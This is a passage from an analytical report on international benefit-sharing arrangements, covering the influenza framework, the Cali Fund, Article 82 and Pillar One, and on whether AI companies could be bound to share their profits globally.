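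At the October 2026 summit in Armenia, the president of the meeting proposed a decision that would keep the suggested rates and set up a working group to develop the system further. The draft, the CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would also give paying companies a yearly certificate. The certificate would be worth paying for if national governments accepted it as proof that a company had met its obligations, but the draft leaves its legal effect to later work. Under the draft, the fund could start distributing money before the next summit only if its receipts reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected.

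Some countries have done better by controlling access themselves. Under the Nagoya Protocol, an earlier agreement linked to the CBD, a government can require a permit and a contract before anyone collects genetic material on its territory. Twenty-two countries reported receiving a total of about $50 million over an average of eight and a half years, according to the lawyers Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026). That is about $280,000 a year for each country, which in some of them may not cover the cost of running a permit office. But the total is still about 7,000 times what the Cali Fund has raised.

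### Oil from the outer continental shelf

The Convention also requires payments separate from the royalties on seabed mining. A coastal state's rights to seabed minerals extend beyond the usual 200 nautical miles where its continental shelf does. Every extension made the Area smaller, so landlocked and other states wanted something in return. The compromise was Article 82, which requires a coastal state to pay for oil, gas and minerals produced beyond 200 miles.

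The state owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it owes 1% of the value or volume of output, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth. The state pays through the Authority, which must divide the money among the Convention's members, giving particular attention to the poorest and the landlocked. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral is exempt.

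Suppose a field produces oil worth $3 billion a year for five years, and output then falls by 10% a year. The state would owe $27 million in year 6 and about $100 million in year 12. Over the twelve years it would pay about $505 million on $29 billion of oil, or 1.7%. The oil company recovers much of its investment before the payments start, but those first five years are also usually a field's most productive.

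No member appears to have owed a payment by late 2026, because none is known to have produced oil or gas commercially that far out for more than five years. The first payments will most likely be for Bay du Nord, a field about 500 kilometres off Newfoundland that the Norwegian company Equinor plans to develop. If production begins in the early 2030s, Canada will first owe money in the second half of that decade, more than fifty years after negotiators agreed on the rates.

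Article 82 has survived better than the seabed mining terms because it is outside Part XI, so the 1994 Agreement left its payment rates unchanged. It would be hard for Canada to deny that it owed something. But Canada would measure its own output, and the Authority has no express power to audit it. The other members also have nothing left to withhold, since they have already recognised the coastal states' rights to the outer shelf. They could take Canada to an international tribunal, a stronger remedy than anyone has against a company that ignores the Cali Fund. No state has yet received a large bill, so we don't know whether that remedy is enough to make one pay.

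### Taxing the largest companies where they sell

Countries usually tax a foreign company only if it has an office, factory or other physical presence there. A technology company can therefore earn billions from customers in a country and pay little tax there. In October 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a plan to change this, known as Pillar One. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, organised the talks.

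The main part of the plan would apply to companies with more than €20 billion of revenue and a profit margin above 10%. A quarter of the profit above that margin would become taxable in the countries where the customers are:

profit reallocated = 25% × (profit − 10% of revenue)

Each country could then tax a share of this sum proportional to the company's sales there. In its 2025 financial year, Apple made about $133 billion before tax on $416 billion of revenue. Its profit above 10% of revenue was about $91 billion, so countries would share the right to tax roughly $23 billion. A country with 1% of Apple's sales could tax $230 million of profit and, at a rate of 20%, collect $46 million. This estimate ignores adjustments for profit that Apple already reports there.

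The OECD estimated in 2023 that the plan would reallocate about $200 billion of profit a year and raise total tax revenue by $17 billion to $32 billion. Those sums are far larger than anything the other arrangements were likely to produce. But they would go to the countries where the companies have customers, so the countries where people can afford the least of what the companies sell would receive the least.

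The negotiators had learned from earlier treaties that came into force without the most important states. Under the text published in October 2023, the treaty comes into force only once it is ratified by at least 30 states that together hold at least 600 of 999 points. Each country's points reflect how many of the affected companies have their headquarters there. The United States has 486 points, so the treaty cannot come into force without it.

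American officials had helped shape the plan under President Biden, partly because other governments promised to drop their own taxes on digital services in return. However, the Senate was never likely to give it the two-thirds vote it needed. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force or effect in the United States. The treaty had not come into force by late 2026, and no company has paid tax under it. In January 2026 governments also agreed to exempt American multinationals from much of the plan's other half, a global minimum tax.

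Some countries collect money without an agreement. Britain introduced a 2% tax on the revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces in 2020, and raised roughly £800 million from it in the 2024–25 tax year. The companies pay because they want to keep their British customers. Canada passed a similar tax, but in June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. Both taxes fell mainly on American companies, but Canada had far more to lose because it sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States.

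### What separates the payers from the rest?

The next table compares the arrangements on four conditions that might explain why influenza companies pay and most others do not.

| | Does the payer need continued access? | Is a fixed sum due early? | Who asks for the money? | Do the payers' home states agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza framework | Yes, to new viruses every year | Yes | WHO, by invoice | Yes, in 2011 |
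| Plant treaty | Partly; many seeds are available elsewhere | No | Nobody, until a company reports a sale | Mostly; the United States joined only in 2017 |
| Cali Fund | No; the data are free | No | Nobody has a claim | Many do, but the United States is outside |
| Article 82 | No; the state already controls the shelf | No | The Authority receives it, but the state works out the sum | The payers are states that accepted the duty |
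| Pillar One | Yes, to customers | No | National tax offices | Not the United States |

Plant breeders have mostly kept to the plant treaty's contracts, which are enforceable in court, but they owed little because they could avoid triggering payment. Their small payments therefore don't show that the law makes no difference. A binding duty that the payer can avoid triggering raises less money than a legally weak duty that is billed every year, such as the influenza contributions, which are not enforceable in court.

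The drug industry provides the most useful comparison, since many of the same companies could pay into both the influenza framework and the Cali Fund. They have given $350 million to the influenza framework and almost nothing to the Cali Fund. One explanation is that WHO controls access to the viruses, while nobody controls access to the data. The amounts owed may also matter, since a single large drug company might owe the Cali Fund $50 million, while the whole industry owes the influenza framework $28 million a year. Companies might have paid the Cali Fund if they had owed it less, but the plant treaty suggests that a low rate isn't enough, because its users owed less than 1% of sales and still found ways to owe nothing.

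Access works as leverage only if the payer will need it again and cannot get it elsewhere. Sorghum breeders could turn to another gene bank. Coastal states needed the rest of the world's recognition only once, when they extended their claims. An influenza vaccine maker needs access every year. Even then, WHO would hesitate to cut it off, because the people the framework exists to protect would lose the vaccine.

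Besides raising money, a fixed sum that falls due early makes it easy to check whether companies have paid. WHO can report that companies paid 97% of their 2021 contributions because it knows how much it asked for. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for the plant treaty, because nobody knows how many products should have triggered a payment. This makes it hard to tell a company that is evading payment from one that has not yet sold anything. The seabed contractors' annual fee of $1 million would have been as easy to check as the WHO contributions, but the 1994 Agreement postponed it until commercial production.

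WHO also spends the contributions on its own influenza work, so its staff notice when the money is late. A collector that doesn't depend on the money may not try as hard to collect it.

The home state's consent seems to matter most when the sums are large. No government had much reason to protect its drug companies from a bill of $700,000. Pillar One would have let other countries tax tens of billions of dollars of American companies' profits, and the United States could stop it by not ratifying. Britain's digital tax shows that a country with a valuable market can sometimes collect without that consent, but, as Canada found, this depends on how the home state can retaliate.

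The conditions that made influenza companies willing to pay also kept the payments small. Pfizer sold about $37 billion of covid vaccine in 2021. If an influenza pandemic brought a company sales on that scale, its contract with WHO might require it to donate or reserve some of the doses. Its share of the industry's yearly contribution would also rise, but the industry would still owe $28 million in total.

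## Does the seabed comparison hold for AI?

Influenza vaccine makers need viruses that WHO controls, and seabed miners need a right to their site that banks and customers will recognise, but AI companies need no such permission. AI companies also differ from seabed miners in other ways, only some of which make a binding promise harder.

| | Seabed mining | AI | Effect on a binding promise |
|---|---|---|---|
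| Right to the resource | From an international body | From national property law | Easier for the home state to enforce, harder for anyone else |
| Humanity's claim | Stated in a treaty | Mostly a moral argument | Harder |
| Profits | None so far | Large revenues and public shareholders | Easier to measure, harder to agree |
| Sunk capital | Mostly ships and machines that can leave | Data centres | Easier for the states that host them |
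| Outsiders' leverage | Recognition, ports and customers | Markets and parts of the chip supply chain | Harder for poor countries |
| Rivals | All have to sell metal | Some give their models away | Harder |
| Form of benefit | Money and some training | Money, access, computing power or training | Easier to start, but easier to withdraw |

### Who owns the resource?

No state rules the Area, so a miner there has to get its title from the Authority or rely on an untested American permit. A frontier AI developer can rely on ordinary national law to buy chips, rent land and protect its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) as a trade secret.

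This makes it easier for the government of the company's home country to enforce a promise. If Congress taxed AI windfalls, American officials could inspect the accounts and seize the property of a company that refused to pay. The Authority, by contrast, can fine a contractor or cancel its contract but has no police. However, Congress would also decide how much of the money went abroad, and other countries have no legal title to withhold if they think the amount is too small.

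Governments do control a weaker form of recognition, because an AI developer relies on foreign courts to stop local companies from copying its software. A government could refuse this protection to developers that shared nothing. But members of the World Trade Organization have already promised to protect one another's trade secrets, and breaking that promise could lead to trade sanctions.

### Is AI a common inheritance?

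Supporters of sharing reply that AI companies also depend on something that belongs to everyone. The AI Pledge for Humanity, which more than 1,000 people have signed, points out that developers trained their models on other people's writing, pictures and music, and relied on taxpayer-funded research. Its signatories promise to invest "meaningfully" from their AI-related earnings in schemes such as a universal basic income, but each signatory decides what counts as meaningful.

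In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) give a philosophical version of the argument. They claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because its makers draw on a "global tree of knowledge". Scientists have built up this knowledge over centuries by taking from it and adding to it, so a company that takes a great deal owes something back. Publishing its research may not be enough, and may be unsafe if others could use it to do harm. The company also depends on people working today, such as teachers, miners and power grid staff, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that wages and taxes repay all of them fairly.

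One objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that if your neighbours broadcast music over loudspeakers and you enjoy it, you do not thereby owe them a day's work running the system. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers, unlike passive listeners, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. That is a good answer to Nozick, but it would apply equally to a drug company that uses published biology or an engineer who learned mathematics at a state school, so they would owe a debt too.

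Knowledge also differs from nodules because using it does not deplete it. Mining a nodule leaves one fewer for everybody else, but training a model on an encyclopedia does not take it from any reader. Particular writers may still lose income, and some have a legal claim. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit in which the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Those authors could sue because they held copyrights in particular books, whereas humanity holds no copyright in its accumulated knowledge.

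It is also doubtful that everyone has contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider fishers, young children and the inhabitants of remote islands, and concede that the claim may not be fully universal unless humanity also owns some of the natural resources that go into the technology. But they think nobody could separate out each person's contribution, so sharing with everyone is the best practical course. They accept that inventors may deserve more than others, and reject only an exclusive right to the benefits.

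The argument is a reasonable case that developers owe something, but it does not settle how much, or whether everyone should get the same. It also has little legal force. The closest equivalent to a common heritage clause is Article 15 of a 1966 human rights covenant, which recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications" but does not specify any payment. More than 170 states, including China, have joined the covenant. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it. States declared the seabed a common heritage before any company had a mine there to protect.

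### Profits that already exist

Seabed miners have never had any profits to share, so we can't tell from their history how a rich industry would have treated the same terms. AI companies already have revenue, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI's was running at more than $20 billion a year. A 1% charge on $20 billion would raise $200 million, about seven times what the whole influenza industry owes WHO each year. Payments could begin now and grow, without anyone having to define a windfall first.

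Shareholders in AI companies have already paid for profits they expect to keep. In November 2026, investors bought Anthropic shares at a price that valued the company at about $1.4 trillion. If Anthropic made a believable promise to give away a tenth of its future profits, its value should fall by roughly $140 billion at once. Some of that loss would fall on voters, through their pension funds and savings. In 1982, nobody had paid a comparable price for a share in the seabed nodules.

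### Whose hand grows stronger?

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how a foreign mining company's bargaining position weakens over time, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. Before it invests, the company can choose another country, so governments offer it low taxes. Once the company has dug a mine, it cannot move it, and the government can ask for more. Zambia and Chile took over their foreign-owned copper mines around that time. The 1994 Agreement protects seabed contractors from this pressure by letting them refuse new payment terms.

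Data centres face the same pressure. Suppose one costs $10 billion and earns $3 billion a year above its running costs for five years. Ignoring interest, the company would not build it if it expected a tax of more than $1 billion a year, because it would not recover the $10 billion. Once the data centre was built, the company would do better to pay a tax of $2.5 billion a year than to close it.

The owner of a data centre has defences that a copper company lacked. It can ship out the chips, which account for much of the cost, and run its models elsewhere. The chips also lose most of their value within a few years, so a government that demands too much from the first data centre may not get a second. Stephen Kobrin, who tested Vernon's idea on factories in developing countries in 1987, found that it did not fit industries well when their technology changed fast, because the host country still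 needed the company's next product.

Any leverage that remains belongs to the states that host data centres, above all the United States. A country that only buys AI may instead lose leverage over time. Before its hospitals and tax office depend on a model, it can choose another supplier or do without. A few years later, switching could be slow and expensive. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn that states with frontier developers could exploit such dependence by threatening to cut off access. A buyer that wants to attach conditions should therefore do so early, although a developer has little to lose at that stage by ignoring a small market.

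### What do outsiders control?

A country can charge a company no more for access to its market than the company earns there. Suppose a developer makes $2 trillion in profit a year, of which 40%, or $800 billion, comes from countries without frontier developers. If those countries acted together, they could in principle demand the $190 billion that the Windfall Clause's example schedule would produce. If the poorest countries account for 1% of the profit, they could get at most $20 billion on their own, and their citizens would lose the service if the company left. A coalition would also have to withstand the kind of American pressure that made Canada drop its digital tax.

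Some leaders already want to attach conditions to market access, though for safety more than money. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, President Macron of France said companies should have to accept the security principles of his Paris Call before entering a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted the power to switch off a model to be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank.

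A few countries could do much more by withholding equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States had to coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea because the supply chain for AI chips runs through all four. If those four added a 5% charge to $300 billion of annual chip sales, they would raise $15 billion a year. But they have little reason to collect money for countries such as Malawi, and they rely on the United States for their defence. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which the United States could withhold in return.

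Other inputs give outsiders less power. If electricity is too expensive in one country, a developer can usually build in another. Countries cannot take back writing that developers have already used, though they could charge for new material. AI models still perform worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a developer that wanted customers who speak them might pay for recordings and texts. Health ministries also hold medical records that nobody can download. Many AI researchers grew up in India or China, but those governments can't withhold researchers who have already left.

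The states that could make payment a condition of access are therefore mostly rich or middle-income, while those with the strongest claim to the money have the least to withhold.

### Free models and cheap services

Seabed miners would compete to sell the same metals, whereas some AI developers, including several in China, publish their models' weights for free, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. According to Dennis and colleagues, people in more than 150 countries downloaded Llama 2, an early model of this kind from Meta.

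Open-weight models improve a country's bargaining position, because they give it an alternative if a developer rejects its terms. But they also reduce the revenue it can collect. A country that charged 10% on AI services would encourage its users to switch to a free model, whose developer might have no sales there to tax. Competition from free models also lowers prices, and if prices fall far enough, no company will earn an AI windfall.

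Failing to make these pledges binding would not necessarily be bad for humanity. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes between benefits that spread passively through markets and those spread by deliberate schemes. Markets have often spread most of the benefits of innovation. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. Suppose AI creates $10 trillion of value a year and developers keep 2%, or $200 billion, as profit. Giving a fifth of that profit to poor countries would transfer $40 billion. Raising those countries' share of the other $9.8 trillion by one percentage point would be worth $98 billion to them.

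Prices are still a barrier, but they are falling. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Dennis and colleagues wrote that no leading developer then charged less in poorer countries. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month, or about $4.50, and it has long offered a free version. OpenAI made these offers to attract customers, without a treaty requiring them.

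The market does less for people who cannot get online. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July 2026 that a third of humanity is still offline, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The market may also fail people whose work AI replaces. A bookkeeper in Nairobi who loses her job will not make up her salary by using a cheap chatbot. Seabed mining posed a similar problem, because cheaper nickel would have helped everyone who bought it but hurt Cuba, which sold it. Many developing countries compete on cheap labour, and AI could take away that advantage. And if a developer did earn a windfall, it would probably be keeping much more than 2% of the value it created.

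Cheap AI services will probably benefit poor countries somewhat even without transfers, and they are a good reason to spend early money on electricity and internet connections. But they don't justify dropping transfers altogether, since the people who lose most may have the least to spend.

### Cash or access?

Dennis and colleagues sort the ways to share AI's benefits into three groups: resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and trained staff; access to finished systems; and money. They note that recipients may prefer cash to resources or access of the same value, because they can spend it on AI or on anything else. A clinic, for example, may need a refrigerator more than a chatbot.

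Companies have reasons to prefer giving access instead of money. If a service sells for $10 billion and costs $3 billion to run, the developer can give it away and announce a $10 billion gift while spending only $3 billion. Some users may also become paying customers when the free period ends. A promise of access should therefore specify a quantity, such as hours on a given type of chip, instead of a dollar value that the company sets itself.

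Access is also easier to take back than cash. A developer can end free access overnight, whereas a donor cannot close a school that a government has already paid for with donated money. Dennis and colleagues worry that a country that had planned around free access could end up more vulnerable than if it had never received it. Donors may also add conditions, such as using only one company's cloud or not building a competing model.

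Criminals could also misuse computing power and the most capable models. A developer can reduce this risk by running the model on its own computers and monitoring its use, but this makes the recipient even more dependent on the developer. Training people is safer, and its benefits last longer because nobody can take a skill away. It also costs little, as it has for the seabed contractors, so a company could deliver all the training it promised while sharing very little of its wealth.

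### The proposed UN fund

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). His response, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), proposes a Global Fund for AI with initial commitments of $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would spend two to four years helping countries with almost no AI capacity acquire basic computing power, data, skills and a national strategy. Donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would sit on its steering committee, and the fund would close once it had met its goals.

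All contributions would be voluntary. Governments and foundations would provide most of the money, and technology platforms could add 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. On $1 trillion of transactions, that would raise $100 million to $500 million. The report compares this with a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But France and other countries collect that charge as a tax, so passengers have to pay it.

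Another of the report's options, bonds backed by government pledges, would bind donors more firmly. For the vaccine alliance Gavi, governments signed legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank turned these pledges into bonds and sold them, so Gavi could spend the money at once while the governments repaid investors over time. A government that broke its pledge would let down bondholders as well as children in poor countries, and bondholders can make it more expensive for a government to borrow. The United Nations suggests similar bonds for AI, but these would still depend on governments choosing to sign the pledges in the first place.

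Funding has been slow. UN News (2026) reported that in February 2026 Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. In July he promised recommendations soon, but in November the fund was still a proposal. An existing UN fund that pools donations for digital projects had received commitments of $8.6 million by March 2026, according to UNDP's *DCF 2025 annual report* (2026). That is about 0.3% of the $3 billion target.

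### Benefits in return for safety

A treaty could also trade benefits for something rich states want. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that many international agreements amount to deals, such as the Nagoya Protocol's exchange of money for genetic resources. In an AI treaty, states without frontier developers could offer to follow safety rules. Dennis and colleagues describe a "Grand Bargain" in which states would have to join such an agreement to get access to AI's benefits. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes further and proposes a jointly owned developer whose members would share the gains.

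*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a proposal that would penalize countries for staying out. An international body would certify states that enforced its safety standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A country would then join partly for the benefits and partly to keep its suppliers and customers.

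This kind of deal has an advantage over the seabed terms because frontier states would need the other side's cooperation every year. If they stopped paying, their partners could stop inspecting data centres or enforcing export controls. The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology. That treaty has lasted, but the continuing inequality between the two groups has caused growing resentment.

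A safety deal would also be a poor way to share benefits with everyone, because rich states would offer the most to countries that could build or host a dangerous system. The Gulf states could demand large payments for holding back, while Malawi could demand little because it has little ability to do either. That may change if powerful models become cheap enough to run anywhere, since every country's cooperation would then matter.

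### What have governments agreed?

| Step | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | A request for voluntary financing options, which the UN has since delivered |
| UN capacity-building network | Exchange of expertise; more than 20 countries had nominated centres by July 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | A Chinese-led body with 29 signatory countries at its launch |
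| Agreement between the United States and China, 2026 | A narrow deal on AI incidents |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Security principles, with 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders as signatories by 23 November |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | An appeal for more investment in AI capacity in developing countries |

The figure for the Chinese-led organisation comes from Mills (2026), *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, an article on a small news site. Participants at the Bridgetown summit also proposed that governments, businesses and charities give countries basic computing power through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's call for others to invest is not binding. No government appears to have accepted a duty to share AI profits with the world.

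The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. Developing countries mostly asked for access and a say in the rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits, and that Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI but warned against "a new form of gatekeeping".

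The United States is home to most of the leading AI developers. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the Assembly his country "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI. He was speaking about control, not payment, but an international body could hardly collect a share of American companies' profits without some authority over them. The General Assembly has adopted no declaration on AI like the 1970 seabed declaration, which the United States supported.
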